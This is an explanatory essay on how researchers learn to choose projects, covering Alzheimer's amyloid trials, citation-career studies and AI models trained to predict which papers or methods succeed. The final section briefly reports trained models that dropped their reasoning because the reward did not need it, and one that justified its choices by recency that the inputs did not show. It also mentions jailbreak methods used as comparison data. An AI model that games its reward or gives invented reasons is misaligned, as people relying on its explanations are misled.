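| Wrong cause, or low dose | EMERGE and ENGAGE (aducanumab) | More drug helps only if amyloid matters | 2015–2019 | The two trials disagreed |
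| Wrong cause, or too late | TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3 (donanemab) | Clearing plaque before symptoms helps only if amyloid matters | 2021–2027 | None yet |
| Wrong form, or low dose | A4 (solanezumab) | Four times the dose of the same drug | 2014–2023 | No benefit, which favours wrong form |
| Wrong form, or too late | A4 (solanezumab) | The same drug before symptoms | 2014–2023 | No benefit, which favours wrong form |
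| Low dose, or too late | Study 201 (lecanemab) | Several doses at the same stage of disease | 2012–2018 | Highest dose did best, which favours low dose |

These five trials add up to about 28 years of work. Companies ran them partly in parallel, so the whole programme takes about 15 years from solanezumab's first failure. A single team running them one after another would have needed most of a career to explain that failure.

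Several of the trials were also confounded in other ways. In A4, the researchers quadrupled the dose partway through. Because A4 changed both the dose and the timing of treatment, a success could not have shown which change mattered. Its failure is evidence against both, but some participants had already spent years on the low dose, and even the higher dose may have been too low.

Aducanumab's dose also changed during its trials. Biogen argued that ENGAGE had failed because fewer of its participants received the full high dose for long enough. That may be true, but the company found this explanation after seeing the results. It began a new trial in 2022 to settle the matter, then abandoned both the trial and the drug in 2024.

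Study 201 tested several doses of lecanemab in 856 people. *Therapeutic Advances in Targeting the Amyloid-β Pathway for Alzheimer's Disease* reports that after 12 months there was a 64% chance that the highest dose had slowed decline by more than a quarter, below the 80% the trial needed to meet its main goal. After 18 months, decline on the 18-point scale was 26% slower at that dose. But during the trial, European regulators asked that carriers of a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's stop receiving the highest dose. The highest-dose group therefore had fewer carriers than the placebo group, which may account for some of the difference.

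A calculation with invented probabilities shows how slowly such trials sort out the explanations. Suppose a researcher in 2012 considers all four equally likely. She gives lecanemab a 5% chance of success if amyloid is the wrong cause, 50% if solanezumab bound the wrong form or its dose was too low, and 20% if treatment came too late. She thinks A4 is certain to fail if amyloid is the wrong cause or solanezumab bound the wrong form, and has a 50% chance of failing if the dose was too low and a 30% chance of failing if treatment came too late.

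| | Wrong cause | Wrong form | Low dose | Too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After solanezumab's failure in 2012 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| After lecanemab's success in 2022 | 4% | 40% | 40% | 16% |
| After A4's failure in 2023 | 6% | 58% | 29% | 7% |

After eleven years, she has nearly ruled out two explanations and is 58% sure of a third, "wrong form". But she left out one that critics consider likely, that amyloid is only one cause among several. Suppose she had included it at the start, with all five explanations equally likely, and thought that if it were true, lecanemab would have a 50% chance of a small benefit and A4 would certainly fail. It and "wrong form" would now each be at 37%, so her confidence in 2023 depends heavily on which explanations she thought of in 2012.

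TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3 may be the trial that best distinguishes these two, because a drug that clears plaque before symptoms appear should work much better if amyloid is the main cause. The registry entry, *A Donanemab (LY3002813) Study in Participants With Preclinical Alzheimer's Disease (TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3)*, lists 2,996 participants, a start date of August 2021 and a completion date of November 2027. The trial was still under way in September 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el terreno para su tratamiento* (2026). A large benefit would strongly support the 1992 hypothesis. If the benefit is small or absent, a supporter can still say that treatment should have begun earlier, since plaques start to form many years before symptoms. Each such reply might take another six years to test.

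### Why plaque was a weaker signal than sensitivity

Doctors can see on a brain scan within months whether a drug is removing plaque, but they need a year or more to measure whether it slows cognitive decline. Plaque removal therefore served as a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Designers of AI agents do something similar when they reward intermediate steps that they expect to lead to the goal.

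LIGO's sensitivity was a good early signal because physicists had independent evidence of how it related to detections. They knew how gravitational waves weaken with distance, and they could count galaxies. The Alzheimer's drug trials, by contrast, were meant to test the link between plaque and dementia, so only researchers who already believed the amyloid hypothesis had reason to take plaque removal as good news for patients. The FDA relied on that link when it approved aducanumab in 2021, although no drug had yet clearly shown it.

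Some evidence already suggested that the link was weak. Many older people have plaques and no dementia. In 2008 researchers reported on the brains of eight people who had received the AN1792 vaccine in an early trial and later died. Seven had developed severe dementia, including people with almost no plaque left. They may have received the vaccine too late, but if so, removing plaque is a useful signal only at some unknown stage of the disease. Aducanumab removed plaque in both of its large trials, but patients benefited in at most one.

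Nobody could calculate how much a given reduction in plaque would change symptoms either. By contrast, when LIGO's engineers doubled the sensitivity, they could predict that detections would rise about eightfold. Lecanemab lowered amyloid by about 59 centiloids from an average of about 78, on a scale where 0 is typical of healthy young people and 100 of people with Alzheimer's dementia. Removing about three quarters of the amyloid was accompanied by a 27% slower decline, a difference of 0.45 points.

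By comparing drugs, researchers can now start to estimate how much a given reduction in plaque helps patients, since the drugs that clear the most plaque seem to work best. But Demir and Karakuş Dilbaz (2026) point out in *Anti-Amyloid Monoclonal Antibodies in Early Alzheimer Disease* that the trials differed in their patients, doses and measures, which makes comparisons between them unreliable.

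A plaque scan also doesn't measure harm that a drug can cause in other ways, such as injury from brain swelling, so a drug could reduce plaque and leave patients no better off. LIGO had no similar problem, because the team added test signals that would have revealed a false improvement in sensitivity.

Plaque measurements also stop being informative once a drug has removed most of the plaque. In Psychiatric Times' *Developments in Donanemab With Brandy Matthews, MD*, Matthews, who works for Lilly, says that among patients who had responded well enough to stop donanemab after a year, more than 75% had amyloid below the level visible on a scan within 76 weeks. Their amyloid then returned at about 2.4 centiloids a year, so it would take ten years to regain 24. Further scans can show that the plaque is still gone, but much longer trials are needed to find out whether the patients are better off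 for it.

### What one career could teach

Weiss was 39 when he published his design and 82 when LIGO detected a gravitational wave, too old to use the result to choose another project of the same length. A younger physicist who joined as a student at 25 in 1994 was 46 at the detection and had perhaps twenty working years left to apply what she had learned. By then she had seen hundreds of changes to the detectors succeed or fail, so she probably knew a lot about building sensitive instruments.

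She had only one result by which to judge her choice of research direction. If sound ways of choosing succeed 60% of the time and poor ones 40%, as assumed earlier, one success raises her confidence that hers is sound from 50% to 60%. She may also wrongly conclude that she should persist through years without results on any project. Persisting made sense at LIGO because the team had predicted those years and knew when a lack of results would begin to count against them. She could reasonably look for those conditions in her next project, but she would need to study other projects to find out how often those that meet them succeed.

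An Alzheimer's researcher who was 28 in 1992 was 62 in 2026 and had seen nine sets of results from large or well-known amyloid trials, compared with the LIGO physicist's single detection. She learned a lot from them about antibodies, doses and how to select patients, but less about whether amyloid was the right choice, because she could blame each failure on the drug or the trial. If she had written down before each trial which result would make her leave the field, she would at least have known when she was changing her standards.

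She also had almost no results from the directions she turned down. In 2026 Biogen reported on CELIA, a trial of diranersen, which lowers tau. According to BioSpace's *CTAD 2026* (2026), the 60 patients on one dose declined 38% less over two years than the 115 who began on placebo. A neurologist told Volpe (2026), in *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline*, that the absolute difference was 1.09 points on the 18-point scale. That is more than twice lecanemab's benefit, but the trial missed its main goal, higher doses did no better, and the difference could still be due to chance.

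If a larger trial confirms the benefit, a colleague who moved from amyloid to tau in 2012 will have waited well over a decade to learn that tau was worth pursuing. Neither of them will be able to conclude from this that amyloid was the wrong choice, because Hardy and Higgins proposed in 1992 that amyloid causes the tau tangles.

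## What thousands of careers show about learning to choose

The LIGO physicist had only one result to judge her choice by, and the Alzheimer's researcher could explain away each of hers. Most scientists work on smaller projects and publish dozens of papers, which gives them more to learn from. If they use earlier results to choose better projects, their later papers should do better on average. Publication records for thousands of scientists show that, on the whole, later papers do about as well as earlier ones.

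### Where a physicist's best paper falls

The best-known test is *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, by Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016). From 236,884 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals, they selected the 2,887 who had published for at least 20 years, with ten or more papers and at least one every five years. They counted each paper's citations ten years after publication and identified each physicist's most-cited paper.

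A physicist's most-cited paper usually comes early or in mid-career. This could reflect a decline with age, or it could be because physicists publish more in some years than in others, and a year with more papers has more chances to contain the most-cited one. To test this, Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citation counts among each physicist's own papers and kept the publication dates fixed. The timing of the most-cited paper followed the same curve in the shuffled careers as in the real ones. In a career of 50 papers, the most-cited one was as likely to be the 5th as the 45th.

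Under the random-impact rule, a scientist's highest-impact paper is equally likely to be any of the papers they publish. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, and John Fenn won one for work he did late in life, after Yale had forced him to retire. Scientists' papers didn't get better in the run-up to their best one or stay better after it. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) found the same rule outside science. Stanley Kubrick's biggest film came 30 years into his career, while Michael Jackson's biggest hit came earlier in his.

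### A personal factor multiplied by luck

Physicists still differ a good deal from one another, and the differences last. Sinatra and colleagues describe a paper's citations as a product:

citations after ten years = Q × p

Q is fixed for each physicist, while p varies from paper to paper and has the same distribution for everyone. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and because log Q and log p are uncorrelated, their variances add. The fitted variances are 0.21 for log Q and 0.93 for log p, so Q explains 0.21/1.14, or 18%, of the variance between papers on a logarithmic scale, and p, or luck, explains the other 82%. A physicist one standard deviation above average in Q gets about 1.6 times as many citations per paper as an average one, while a paper one standard deviation luckier than average gets about 2.6 times as many as an average paper.

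Q matters more over a whole career because luck averages out. A physicist with a Q of 10 who writes 100 papers can expect her best one to get about 250 citations, compared with about 30 for a colleague with a Q of 1.2. If both write twice as many papers, she can expect more than 50 additional citations on her best paper, while her colleague can expect seven. Ranking physicists by Q also identified Nobel laureates better than ranking them by total citations.

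"Luck" here covers everything that varies between one researcher's papers, including a good choice of problem that the researcher didn't manage to repeat. Whatever a researcher does consistently well goes into Q. Sinatra and colleagues describe Q as the ability to make the most of a project whose potential is random, but a physicist who regularly chose better projects would get a high Q too. A physicist with a famous employer might also get a high Q, and Sinatra and colleagues say they don't know where Q comes from. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that talent may not be needed to explain the differences between researchers, because a model in which authors copy citations from other papers' reference lists could also explain them.

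### What a constant Q can hide

Sinatra and colleagues tested whether Q changes by estimating it separately from the first and second halves of the work of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers each. For 95.1% of them, the two values differed no more than they would if the papers had come in random order.

This test is weak for any one physicist. With 25 papers in each half, the difference between the two estimates of log Q has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.93/25), or 0.27, from luck alone. Her Q could rise by up to 70% and we couldn't distinguish the change from luck.

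Noise is much less likely to hide an improvement across the whole sample. If every physicist wrote 50 papers and had a Q 20% higher in the second half, their most-cited papers would fall in that half about 61% of the time, which would be easy to detect among 2,887 people. The real papers show no such pattern. Some physicists may have improved while others got worse, but the citations show no sign of a general improvement.

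They may still have learned something. A physicist may choose 20% better at fifty than at thirty and still see no change in her citations, if she has less time for research or has already done the easier problems in her field. She may also have learned most of what she knows about choosing as a student, before the record contains enough papers to show it. The sample also leaves out everyone who quit early, so we can learn little from it about people whose first choices went badly. But a growing reputation brings later papers a few extra citations, so a flat record could even hide a slight decline in how well scientists choose.

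The data are evidence against the simpler belief that a physicist with thirty years of feedback on her work will choose projects that go on to be cited more. If experience does have that effect, something else offsets it almost exactly.

### Hot streaks

The random-impact rule holds for each of a scientist's top papers taken separately, but those papers tend to come close together. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) studied the careers of 20,040 scientists, as well as artists and film directors. A scientist's two most-cited papers came back to back 1.57 times as often as they did when the order of papers in each career was shuffled.

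In a simple model that reproduces this, a scientist's typical paper gets better at some point, stays better for a while, and then returns to about its old level. When Liu and colleagues fitted the model, 90% of the scientists had at least one such hot streak, most often lasting around 3.7 years, and 68% of those scientists had only one. The streaks began at random points in the sequence of papers, which is why the best paper can turn up anywhere. Scientists published no more papers during a streak than at other times.

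If a scientist had learned something general about choosing problems, her work should improve and stay improved. A rise that fades after four years looks more like she found one good problem and worked through it. In that case, five successful papers from one streak are closer to one piece of evidence about how well she chooses problems than to five. She also can't use these studies' measure of success to recognise the streak while it lasts, because it counts citations ten years after publication. By the time the first paper of the streak is that old, the streak has typically been over for six years.

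What scientists do just before a streak is more encouraging. Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, sorted each scientist's papers into topics according to the references they shared. They then measured how widely she spread her work:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log n

Here pᵢ is the share of her papers on topic i, and n is the number of papers in the period. Ten papers spread evenly over five topics give an H of 0.70. Nine papers on one topic and one on another give 0.14.

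H was unusually high before a streak and unusually low during it. Exploring and then focusing raised the chance that a streak would begin by 19.2% over the baseline. This increase is relative, so a baseline chance of 10% would become about 12%. Exploring without focusing afterwards lowered the chance, as did focusing without exploring first.

The topic a scientist settled on was also less likely than her other topics to be the most recent, most cited or most popular. Liu and colleagues think that scientists weigh up what they have tried and pick a promising direction. If so, they are using their own results to choose and looking past the obvious early signals. But a scientist whose paper succeeds has good reason to stay with its topic, so the success may sometimes cause the focus. The study observed careers without assigning anyone to explore, so it can't show how often that happens.

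### Age, tenure and harder problems

*Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) provides direct evidence that scientists take on different kinds of problems as their careers go on. The researchers followed 12,611 American academics from five years before they received tenure, a permanent job, to five years after. The random-impact rule did not hold for this group. Their most-cited paper tended to come before tenure, and afterwards a smaller share of their papers reached the top 5% of their field. The rule did hold for a comparison group of researchers outside the tenure system.

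The professors also took up more novel and riskier work after tenure, and about two thirds of them started at least one new topic within five years. They may have been choosing worse problems, working less hard, or choosing more ambitious problems that fail more often, and any of these would lower their citations. Tenure can evidently change citation counts enough to hide a modest amount of learning.

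Other studies of age use a measure called disruption, which is high when later papers cite a paper without citing the work it built on, as though it had replaced that work. *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026) describes a study by Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and James Evans of 12.5 million scientists. As scientists aged, they combined earlier ideas in more unusual ways but produced less disruptive work. The average age of their references rose by about a month for each year of their careers, or more than three years over a forty-year career.

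The decline varies a lot between people. *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) covers 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years. Those who worked across many fields were about as likely to write a highly disruptive paper late in their careers as specialists were at the start of theirs, although the generalists published less. *Quantifying the dynamics of peak innovation in scientific careers* (2023) found that the timing of a scientist's most disruptive paper isn't entirely random, based on 27,641 computer scientists and 34,527 physicists.

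Researchers disagree about whether the measure is meaningful. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) rejects it outright. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) suggests that it may mostly capture how far work generalises rather than a capacity for foundational research. Even so, several related measures in that study also fall with academic age. Experience seems to change what scientists choose, but whether the later choices are better depends on what one wants from them.

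Large late improvements in productivity are rare. Times Higher Education's *Late blooming in STEM careers ‘almost never happens’* (2026) reports on 320,564 scientists with at least 25 years of publishing. Very few of those with low early output ever reached the top. The study counted papers, so it shows that productivity is stable but doesn't directly measure judgement.

### Learning from failed attempts

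The clearest signs of learning come from a setting with much faster feedback. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) studied people and groups who failed repeatedly at the same thing. Its data covered 776,721 applications by 139,091 scientists for the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 58,111 start-up companies, and 170,350 terrorist attacks. Success meant winning the grant, selling the company or its shares for a high price, or killing at least one person.

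The next-to-last grant application in a run of failures scored clearly better than the first, which wouldn't happen if success came by chance alone. But long runs of failure were more common than even pure chance predicts, and they should be rare if everybody learned steadily. Yin and colleagues therefore looked for a model in which some people learn and others don't.

In their model, an application consists of many parts, such as the budget and the preliminary data, and each part has a score between 0 and 1. An applicant finds the best version of each part from her last k attempts, with score x*. She rewrites that part with probability (1 − x*)^α and otherwise reuses the best version. Rewriting takes time and produces a random score, which may well be lower. A larger α means she rewrites less.

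Suppose α is 0.6 and her best version of the budget scores 0.9. She rewrites it with probability 0.1^0.6, or about 25%. If she looks only at her last attempt, a single bad rewrite loses the good budget forever. If she looks at the last three, she loses it only after three rewrites in a row, a probability of about 1.6%.

The model has a threshold at k = 1/α, or about 1.7 past attempts when α = 0.6. Applicants who draw on fewer attempts than this lose good parts as fast as they find them, so the quality of their applications stops improving after a few tries, and each one takes about as long as the one before. For applicants above the threshold, quality keeps rising, and the time needed for the nth attempt shrinks roughly as n^(−γ). At the same α, γ is 0 for someone who draws on one past attempt, 0.17 for two, and 0.375 for three or more. Two people who differ only slightly in how many past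 attempts they draw on can therefore end up with very different records.

Nobody could observe k, so Yin and colleagues tested the model on the time between attempts. Among scientists who eventually won a grant, the gaps shrank with γ = 0.36, so if the first gap was 12 months, the fourth would be about seven. γ was 0.51 for start-ups and 0.67 for attacks. Among those who gave up, which meant making no attempt for at least five years, the gaps showed no such trend.

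Scientists who eventually succeeded and those who quit had failed about equally often, and their first attempts were about equally good, but the gaps between their attempts already differed after the second failure. Given one scientist from each group, the timing of their first three failures was enough to tell them apart nearly 70% of the time.

For grants, the evidence on quality is weaker than the evidence on timing. Yin and colleagues report that second attempts improved among the eventual winners but not among the others. For grant applications, an improvement at least that large would turn up by chance about 9% of the time. Short gaps between attempts also have other possible causes. A scientist with a large laboratory can reapply sooner and may win because of the laboratory, while someone who is about to leave research may take longer over each application. The timing is a useful early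 signal of who will succeed, but it doesn't prove that the winners remembered more.

### Why grants are easier to learn from

The NIH reviews applications in cycles of about 120 days, so an applicant usually learns the result within months. Panels discuss roughly half of proposals, and those applicants also get a score that shows how close they came. An applicant's next proposal is the same kind of task and can reuse most of the same parts. Someone choosing a research direction has none of these advantages. She waits years to learn how it turned out, and the direction she chooses next may have little in common with the last one.

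In the model, the applicant also gets a separate score for each part of her application, something researchers seldom have. This makes credit assignment easy, because she can see that the budget was good and the preliminary data were poor.

A grant decision comes quickly because the panel judges a plan before the research is done. Yin and colleagues point to evidence that panel scores correlate with projects' later success, so an applicant who learns to score higher may also be learning to plan better research. But she may equally be learning what panels like. Even with this quick feedback, many applicants never improved, and the average scientist in the records submitted fewer than six applications.

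### How many results it takes to see a difference

Suppose one kind of research direction succeeds 30% of the time and another 20%. That difference is worth knowing about, since it would give a researcher half as many successes again. The standard formula for how many results of each kind she needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives her an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The products in the middle measure how much luck affects each result. The table repeats the calculation for larger differences, assuming a researcher starts one direction every four years.

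| Success rates | Results needed of each kind | Years to start that many directions |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 30% | 290 | 2,320 |
| 20% and 40% | 79 | 632 |
| 20% and 50% | 36 | 288 |
| 20% and 60% | 20 | 160 |

Even when one kind of direction succeeds three times as often as the other, she needs four careers to establish it to this standard.

She doesn't need evidence that would satisfy a scientific journal to make a choice. With five results of each kind, she could prefer the kind with more successes and toss a coin if they tie. If the success rates were 20% and 30%, she would be right 64% of the time, which is better than guessing. But at her pace, trying those ten directions would take her whole forty-year career, leaving no time to choose another.

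### Learning from reasons

Researchers can fairly object that nobody learns this way. A chemist whose project fails knows how nearly it worked, what went wrong and what she would do differently, but the calculation leaves all of that out.

We can quantify part of this objection. Suppose projects' quality follows a bell curve, and a project succeeds if its quality passes some threshold. A change that raises the success rate from 20% to 30% then raises average quality by 0.32 standard deviations. If she sees how well each project did, not only whether it succeeded, she needs about 156 results of each kind instead of 290. If she can also identify and correct for the accidents that caused three quarters of the variation, she needs about 39. That is still about eight times the five of each kind that she could start in a forty-year career.

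Knowing why an experiment turned out as it did helps most when it makes counting results unnecessary. If the chemist finds that her solid reacts with the metal in the electrode and falls apart, she doesn't need 39 more failures to drop it. She already knows enough chemistry to say which other materials will react the same way, so she learns about a whole class of them from one experiment.

But she needs some way to check the reason. If it explains the result of a reaction, she can check it within a week. "The field wasn't ready" or "we should have hired a theorist" may be just as true, but she would have to do another project to find out. Researchers had several good explanations for the failure of the solanezumab trials, and choosing between them required years of work. People can learn a great deal from the details of a project and still be unsure whether they should have started it. That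 would fit the career records, in which scientists change what they work on but their papers, on average, do no better as a result.

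## An AI judge trained on the citation records of other people's papers

A researcher who learns only from her own choices sees how perhaps ten of them turn out in a career, too few to tell a good way of choosing from a slightly worse one. An AI system can learn from choices that other people made years ago, whose results are already on record. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this with citations in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They trained language models on 720,341 comparisons between papers, then used one of the trained models to teach other models to propose research ideas.

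### How the judge learns

Tong and colleagues started with 2.1 million preprints from 2024 and earlier. They paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date, so that neither had the advantage of a busier field or more time to collect citations. They kept a pair only if their citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count. Counts of 20 and 12 qualify, for example, but 100 and 80 don't, because the difference is only 20% of the higher count. About 83% of the resulting pairs are in physics.

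The model reads the titles, abstracts and dates of both papers, writes out some reasoning, and picks the paper it expects to have more citations. It receives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. One complete attempt, from the first word to the reward, is a *rollout*. The model makes eight rollouts for each pair, and the training compares each reward with the average of the eight:

advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

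If six of the eight are right, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. Training makes the text of right answers more likely and of wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from that pair.

The reward depends only on the final choice, so a sensible argument for the less-cited paper earns 0 and a silly argument for the more-cited one earns 1. As in Friedberg's machine, every step in a successful attempt gets credit whether or not it helped, but here the errors may cancel out over hundreds of thousands of pairs.

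### What a score of 82.7% means

Tong and colleagues call the trained model Scientific Judge. They tested it on 1,000 pairs of papers that were not in its training data, showing it each pair once in each order. Language models often favour whichever option comes first, so an answer counts only if it is right in both orders. Random guessing would score 25%, and a model that always chose the first paper would score zero. One small untrained model scored 5.3%.

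The table gives scores for two sizes of model, with about 4 billion and 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The last column covers 904 pairs of papers from 2025, a year later than any paper in the training set.

| Model | Main test | 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 4B before citation training | 58.1% | 64.7% |
| 4B after | 77.3% | 80.9% |
| 30B before citation training | 69.7% | 71.7% |
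| 30B after | 82.7% | 83.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, without citation training | 81.6% | Not reported |

The 30B judge beat GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, by eleven pairs in a thousand, which could easily be chance. GPT-5.4 did better in computer science and worse in physics and mathematics. So the citation training brought a fairly small model level with a strong general one, but the 30B model already judged almost 70% of pairs correctly in both orders before it saw any citation labels.

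The test pairs are also easier than many real decisions. The two papers in each pair differ by at least 32 citations and by at least half of the higher count, so the judge never has to choose between two nearly equal papers. A researcher choosing among her own best ideas would usually face closer comparisons.

Some of what the judge learned carries over to other fields. When Tong and colleagues trained the 30B model only on computer science papers, its score on physics papers rose from 64.4% to 70.9%. On 160 pairs of biology papers, the judge trained on all the fields scored 70.6%, and the untrained model scored 65.0%. That difference is only nine pairs, which is weak evidence that the judge would help a biologist.

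### When a model has already read the answer

A test on old papers can overstate a model's foresight. In 2017 a group at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Text from 2025 includes many later papers that build on it, so a model trained on that text could choose the transformer paper over another from the same month without judging either idea. Researchers call this *leakage*. The main test uses papers from 2024 and earlier, so both GPT-5.4 and Scientific Judge may have been trained on text that shows how some of them turned out.

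To rule this out, researchers can test a model on papers that appeared after its release. Tong and colleagues built their judges from two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, released on 30 July and 6 August 2025, and looked separately at 194 pairs of papers from September to December of that year. Citation training raised the 30B model's score on these pairs from 69.6% to 81.4%, almost as large a gain as on the main test. Leakage therefore explains little of the improvement.

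But papers this new have very short citation records. Tong and colleagues took the counts on 22 July 2026, when the papers from September to December were between seven and eleven months old. With newer papers, we can be surer that the model hasn't seen the outcome in training, but their citation counts are less informative. To test without leakage whether Scientific Judge can predict success after ten years, someone would have to save a copy of the model now and wait until the mid-2030s. They could instead train a model only on text from before, say, 2015 and test it on papers from that year, but that model would have much less to learn from.

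### How much of the delay remains

Scientific Judge avoids the shortage of verdicts that limits human researchers. It learns from hundreds of thousands of comparisons in one training run, all of them available when training begins. But each verdict still takes as long as ever to arrive. If Tong and colleagues had required ten years of citations, a judge trained in 2026 could not have learned from papers published after 2016, which would exclude the transformer and everything built on it.

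They chose newer papers with shorter citation records instead. The model's instructions give the date as 10 December 2025. If the citation counts date from then, the newest papers in the training set had been out for only about a year. The minimum gap of 8 citations removes many pairs of recent papers in which neither is clearly ahead. But a year-old paper can win a pair only by collecting citations quickly, so the recent examples train the judge to favour papers that are cited early over highly novel papers and papers that gain citations slowly.

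The 83.1% score on papers from 2025 has the same weakness, because their citation records were seven to nineteen months long. It shows that the judge can predict an early signal for papers a year newer than those it learned from, but not whether it will be right about the 2025 papers in 2045.

Sleeping beauties are a more extreme case. Preprints go back only to 1991, so no record in the training set is much longer than thirty years. A paper that will take as long to be recognised as the Einstein–Podolsky–Rosen paper did can appear there only as a failure. Such papers are also too rare to affect the score much. If about one paper in a thousand is recognised late, as in the medical data, the main test contains about two of them, and a judge that got both wrong would lose 0.2 points. The accuracy figure therefore barely measures whether the judge can recognise a great idea that everybody else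 is ignoring.

Tong and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest modelling how citations develop over time. Their formal definition of impact is already the sum of a paper's expected citations over an unlimited future. They prove that one paper can rank above another even if both totals grow forever, as long as the gap between them levels off or keeps growing. They assume that the better paper eventually stays ahead, and they consider this assumption mild. It probably is, but the labels come from citation counts on a particular day, which may be long before the better paper takes a lasting lead. Modelling citations would help with ordinary papers, but much less with papers whose citations are slow to rise.

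### Merit and visibility

Citations also depend on visibility, and a judge trained on them may learn to predict fame instead of merit. Scientific Judge doesn't receive author names, so it can't favour famous laboratories by name. But its training labels include any citations those laboratories gain through reputation, so it can learn to favour the topics they work on.

Tong and colleagues tested the judge on 541 pairs of papers that had a computer scientist as a shared author and came from the same subfield and the same three months, and on 245 pairs with very similar titles and abstracts. Across the two tests, citation training improved the 4B and 30B models by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points. The judge must therefore have learned something besides which authors and broad topics do well.

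Tong and colleagues acknowledge that these checks can't remove every bias in citations. The first check controls for topic less closely than the second, which doesn't control for author. Two papers by the same person can also differ in their other authors or in how much publicity they get.

The judge also got better at predicting two other measures of a paper's success. The 30B model's accuracy at picking which of two submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, had received better reviewer scores rose from 76.8% to 88.5%, although these were easy pairs, drawn from the best-rated and worst-rated tenths of each year's submissions. Reviewers score a paper before it has collected many citations, so this result suggests the judge learned something about what experts value. But it also improved from 78.1% to 86.3% at predicting which paper would get more attention in the news and on social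 media. It seems to have learned about both merit and visibility, but these tests don't show how much of each.

The judge's task also differs from a researcher's in a more basic way. The judge reads abstracts, which describe finished work and usually report its results, while a researcher choosing a direction has no results to read yet. A judge that can predict that an abstract saying "we solve a long-standing problem" will attract citations may be no better than anyone else at predicting which problem somebody is about to solve.

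### Teaching a model to propose ideas

Tong and colleagues next used a judge to reward a second kind of model, which they call Scientific Thinker. It reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and proposes eight possible follow-ups, each with its own title and abstract. The 4B judge compares every pair of proposals, 28 comparisons in all, and each proposal's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins. A proposal that beats five of the others gets 5/7, or 0.71.

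The generator gets this feedback without waiting for anybody to do the research. After training on 4,000 papers, the 30B generator's ideas won 81.5% of comparisons with ideas from the same model before training. Most of this improvement didn't depend on citation records. When Tong and colleagues used the 4B model without citation training as the judge, the generator trained with it still won 73.0% of its comparisons.

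Three other language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, decided these contests by majority vote. Tong and colleagues asked them which of the two proposals would get more citations if both were published at the same time. The same three models were also the judges when Scientific Thinker competed against ideas they had proposed themselves. It won 54.2% of those contests on average, up from 30.3% before training.

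Tong and colleagues defend this method with their citation test, in which the three models' majority vote was right for 84.4% of the pairs. But those pairs were real papers reporting completed work, whereas a generated abstract can describe any result, and the generator learns to write whatever the judge rates highly. Tong and colleagues list among their limitations that nobody carried out any of the ideas, and they suggest that future researchers try some of them.

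The choice of starting papers may also steer the generator towards crowded topics. The most successful papers tend to build on work with few citations at the time, whereas Scientific Thinker learned only from papers that people had already noticed.

### Labels that arrive sooner

Citations are only one way to label an idea as good or bad. The table compares them with three others.

| Label | When it arrives | What it leaves out |
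|---|---|---|
| Citation count | After a year for a rough count, after decades for a settled one | Merit that nobody has noticed yet |
| Which idea performs better in experiments | In weeks or months | Whether the problem was worth solving |
| Which proposal experts prefer | The same day | Whether either idea works |
| Reviewers' ratings of a finished project | In about three months | Whether anybody builds on it later |

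Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1 on experimental results. They collected pairs of methods that AI researchers had compared in published papers, such as two ways of getting a language model to ignore its safety rules. They counted the method that won on more benchmarks (standard tests with numerical scores) as the better one. They used 6,000 pairs for training and another 1,585 for testing.

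They guarded against leakage in three ways. Every test pair included at least one method published after 1 June 2024, when GPT-4.1's knowledge ends. The system could search for related papers, but only those from before that date. The descriptions of the methods also left out results, so unlike Scientific Judge, the system had to predict whether an idea would work. Benchmark results don't take years to settle, so researchers can use recent work to prevent leakage without accepting an immature label.

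The trained system judged 77.0% of the pairs correctly, again counting only answers that were right in both orders. Without training, GPT-4.1 scored about 51% with the same search tool. Random guessing would score 25% under this rule, although Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than random guessing. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses the same rule and gives the 25% figure.

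Mule and colleagues trained a small model, with 8 billion parameters, on 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards. It scored 77.1% on methods for processing language, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. On pairs from other fields, published in 2024 or later, both models scored 46%, so those pairs may simply have been harder. Versions of the small model that learned to reason before answering did slightly better there, scoring up to 49%.

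These systems are much better at predicting results than at explaining them. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning first, its score dropped from 77% to 48%. One of Mule and colleagues' models stopped giving reasons partway through training because it could earn the reward without them. Another began to say that an idea was better because it was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates. A chemist would learn little from a system that told her which of two solids to try but not why.

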